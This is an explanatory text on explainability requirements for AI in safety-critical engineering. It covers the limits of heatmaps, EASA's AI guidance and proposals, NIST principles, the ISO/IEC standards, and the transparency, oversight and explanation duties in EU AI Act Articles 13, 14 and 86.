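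Explanations can weaken a safety case more easily than they can strengthen it. Heatmaps that consistently mark a workshop lamp are a good reason to stop and investigate, but a hundred sensible heatmaps may only mean that the method can't reveal the fault. Engineers can measure how well the method reveals faults by planting some. They could train 20 networks on images in which every damaged part has a small mark in the corner, mix them with sound networks, and ask reviewers to pick out the faulty ones from heatmaps alone. If the reviewers find 18 of the 20 and raise few false alarms, a clean review of the real network is evidence against that type of shortcut, though not against others.

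The claim about inspectors needs its own trial because, as EASA warns, inspectors may check less thoroughly when a system they trust reports no defect. Suppose the aid misses 5% of cracks. If inspectors miss a fifth of those, 1% of all cracks get through, but if they trust the aid and miss three fifths, 3% get through. Heatmaps are unlikely to help, since an aid that has missed a crack will usually not mark it.

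Looking at a heatmap also does not independently verify a network's output. EASA (2026) proposed, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output for safety without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The heatmap comes from the same network that missed the crack, so it is not an independent source. Examining the part with ultrasound could provide independent verification.

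Some assurance cases make explainability the goal. One teaching example is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, from Project Bluebird, whose partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the UK air traffic provider NATS. The agent in this example learned to manage aircraft in a simulated copy of London's area control centre. In principle, such a case could succeed for an agent that brought aircraft too close together, as long as controllers could understand why it did so. Approval would still need a separate argument that the agent keeps aircraft apart.

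### Explanations for developers, investigators and pilots

EASA's concept paper separates two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need detail about how the model works. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need to understand an output well enough to act on it.

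Nine objectives cover the developers' side. Applicants should identify who needs explanations, what each group needs, and which methods will meet those needs. An explanation may concern the whole model or a single output. EASA gives saliency maps, local approximations and images that strongly activate a network's filters as examples from computer vision, but it doesn't require SHAP, LIME or any other particular method.

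The other six of the nine objectives cover what supporters of the rival view would call monitoring. The system should indicate its confidence and check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. Applicants should also provide a way to record and retrieve the results of these checks and any other data needed to explain the system's behaviour later. Much of the "explainability" work under EASA's guidance therefore involves no explanation of the model.

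A recording of the system's inputs and outputs matters more to accident investigators than any explanation computed at the time. It should let them reconstruct the sequence of events, and an airborne system needs to store it in memory that survives a crash. With the recorded inputs and an archived copy of the model, investigators can change one reading and see whether the output would have been different, which they could not do with a stored heatmap.

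Ten further objectives concern operators. Explanations should be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed and timely. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens. An explanation may also rightly reduce trust, for instance when it warns of a malfunction.

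One operational objective is that applicants ensure the "validity" of each explanation. This is the listed objective closest to faithfulness. The paper gives detailed advice on timing but suggests no way to demonstrate validity, so an applicant could follow all the advice on presentation and still show pilots a false reason for the system's output. Deletion tests that compare the explanation's ranking of inputs with a random ranking would be an obvious start.

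How much explanation operators need depends on the system's autonomy. If AI merely improves the information on an existing display (level 1A), EASA asks for nothing beyond current design rules. Operational explanations become necessary when AI supports a decision (level 1B), as the inspection aid does. A fully autonomous system (level 3B) doesn't need them because it has no operator. EASA expects development explainability to be needed at every level.

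None of this guidance is binding. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA describes it as a response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal but no second one.

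In June 2026 the agency also published a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). An applicant in late 2026 can therefore work from guidance and proposals, but must agree on much of the evidence with the agency project by project.

### NIST's principles and the technical standards

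Outside aviation, most documents on explainability are voluntary too. The next table applies the principles from NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) to the pump alarm and gives the nearest EASA objective for each.

| NIST principle | For the pump alarm | Nearest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | the alarm comes with evidence or a reason | provide explanations, with more detail on request |
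| Meaningful | the operator can understand the reason | clear form and suitable detail |
| Explanation accuracy | the reason matches how the model reached 80% | validity of the explanation |
| Knowledge limits | the system works only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough | monitoring of inputs and confidence |

NIST separates the principles because a system can satisfy one and fail another. If a system falsely explains that a car stopped in the rain because "the light was red", it satisfies the first two principles but not the third. NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the output, since a system can correctly explain a wrong prediction. Under the fourth principle, a bird species classifier given an image of an apple should decline to answer rather than explain which features make the apple look like a robin.

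The ISO/IEC specification on explainability, TS 6254, describes approaches and methods that "can be used" to meet the objectives of different stakeholders. A supplier who computes SHAP values may therefore be using a recognised method, but the specification does not require SHAP. A customer could still require a particular method in a contract.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as one that shuts down an overheating pump. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in such systems and sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no sufficient set of methods is known. The risk factors it discusses include transparency and explainability, the degree of automation, and the complexity of the environment. As a technical report, it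 sets no requirements.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument for the AI system and gives guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in service. A manufacturer could include heatmaps in that argument, but the heatmaps would have the same limits as in the inspection example. The manufacturer still has to measure how often the system fails to recognise people, because pedestrians' safety depends on it.

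### Which engineering systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, but its main transparency duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many engineering systems are not high-risk. The classification often depends on whether the AI is a safety component, meaning that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property. The table shows how the Act, as adopted in 2024, treats some typical cases.

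| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | yes (Annex III) |
| Safety component of a lift or pressure vessel that needs third-party assessment | yes (Annex I, Section A) |
| Safety component of an aircraft or car that needs third-party assessment | yes, but aviation and vehicle rules are to contain the detailed duties (Annex I, Section B) |
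| Forecast of when to service a factory pump | usually not, unless its failure would endanger someone and the pump's own safety rules bring it in |
| Search for cosmetic defects in finished parts | usually not |
| Software that evaluates inspectors' performance | usually yes (Annex III) |

The Act's recitals list water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component in infrastructure. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules, which is why EASA drafted its proposal.

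In 2026 the EU postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The National Law Review reported the new dates, and the amendment's entry into force on 27 July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At the end of 2026, therefore, providers do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14. The amendment also changed other parts of the Act, so classifying a machine requires the current text rather than the 2024 version.

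### Articles 13, 14 and 86

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not name an explanation method. For the operator of a water-pressure monitor, error rates and the conditions in which the monitor fails may matter more than a feature ranking.

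Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The article gives available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what can help with interpretation, but again does not prescribe any. Since explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, a provider who adds heatmaps to meet the requirement on interpretation could make the one on automation bias harder to meet, and only a trial with users would show whether that had happened.

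Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

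Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of Annex III. If a high-risk safety component leads a grid operator to cut off a district's electricity, the residents can't use Article 86 to ask why, although other laws may give them rights. The exception does not affect Articles 13 and 14, so the operator's staff will still be entitled to a system they can interpret and oversee. Article 86 also doesn't cover lifts, pressure vessels or aircraft, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

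In a factory, the person most likely to have this right to an explanation is an employee. Suppose a plant uses AI to score its inspectors from their inspection records and dismisses one based on the score. Annex III covers AI for monitoring and evaluating workers, so the inspector could ask for an explanation of the AI's part in the dismissal. A list of SHAP values would not be enough, because it doesn't show whether a manager reviewed the score, what else the manager considered or why the score led to dismissal.
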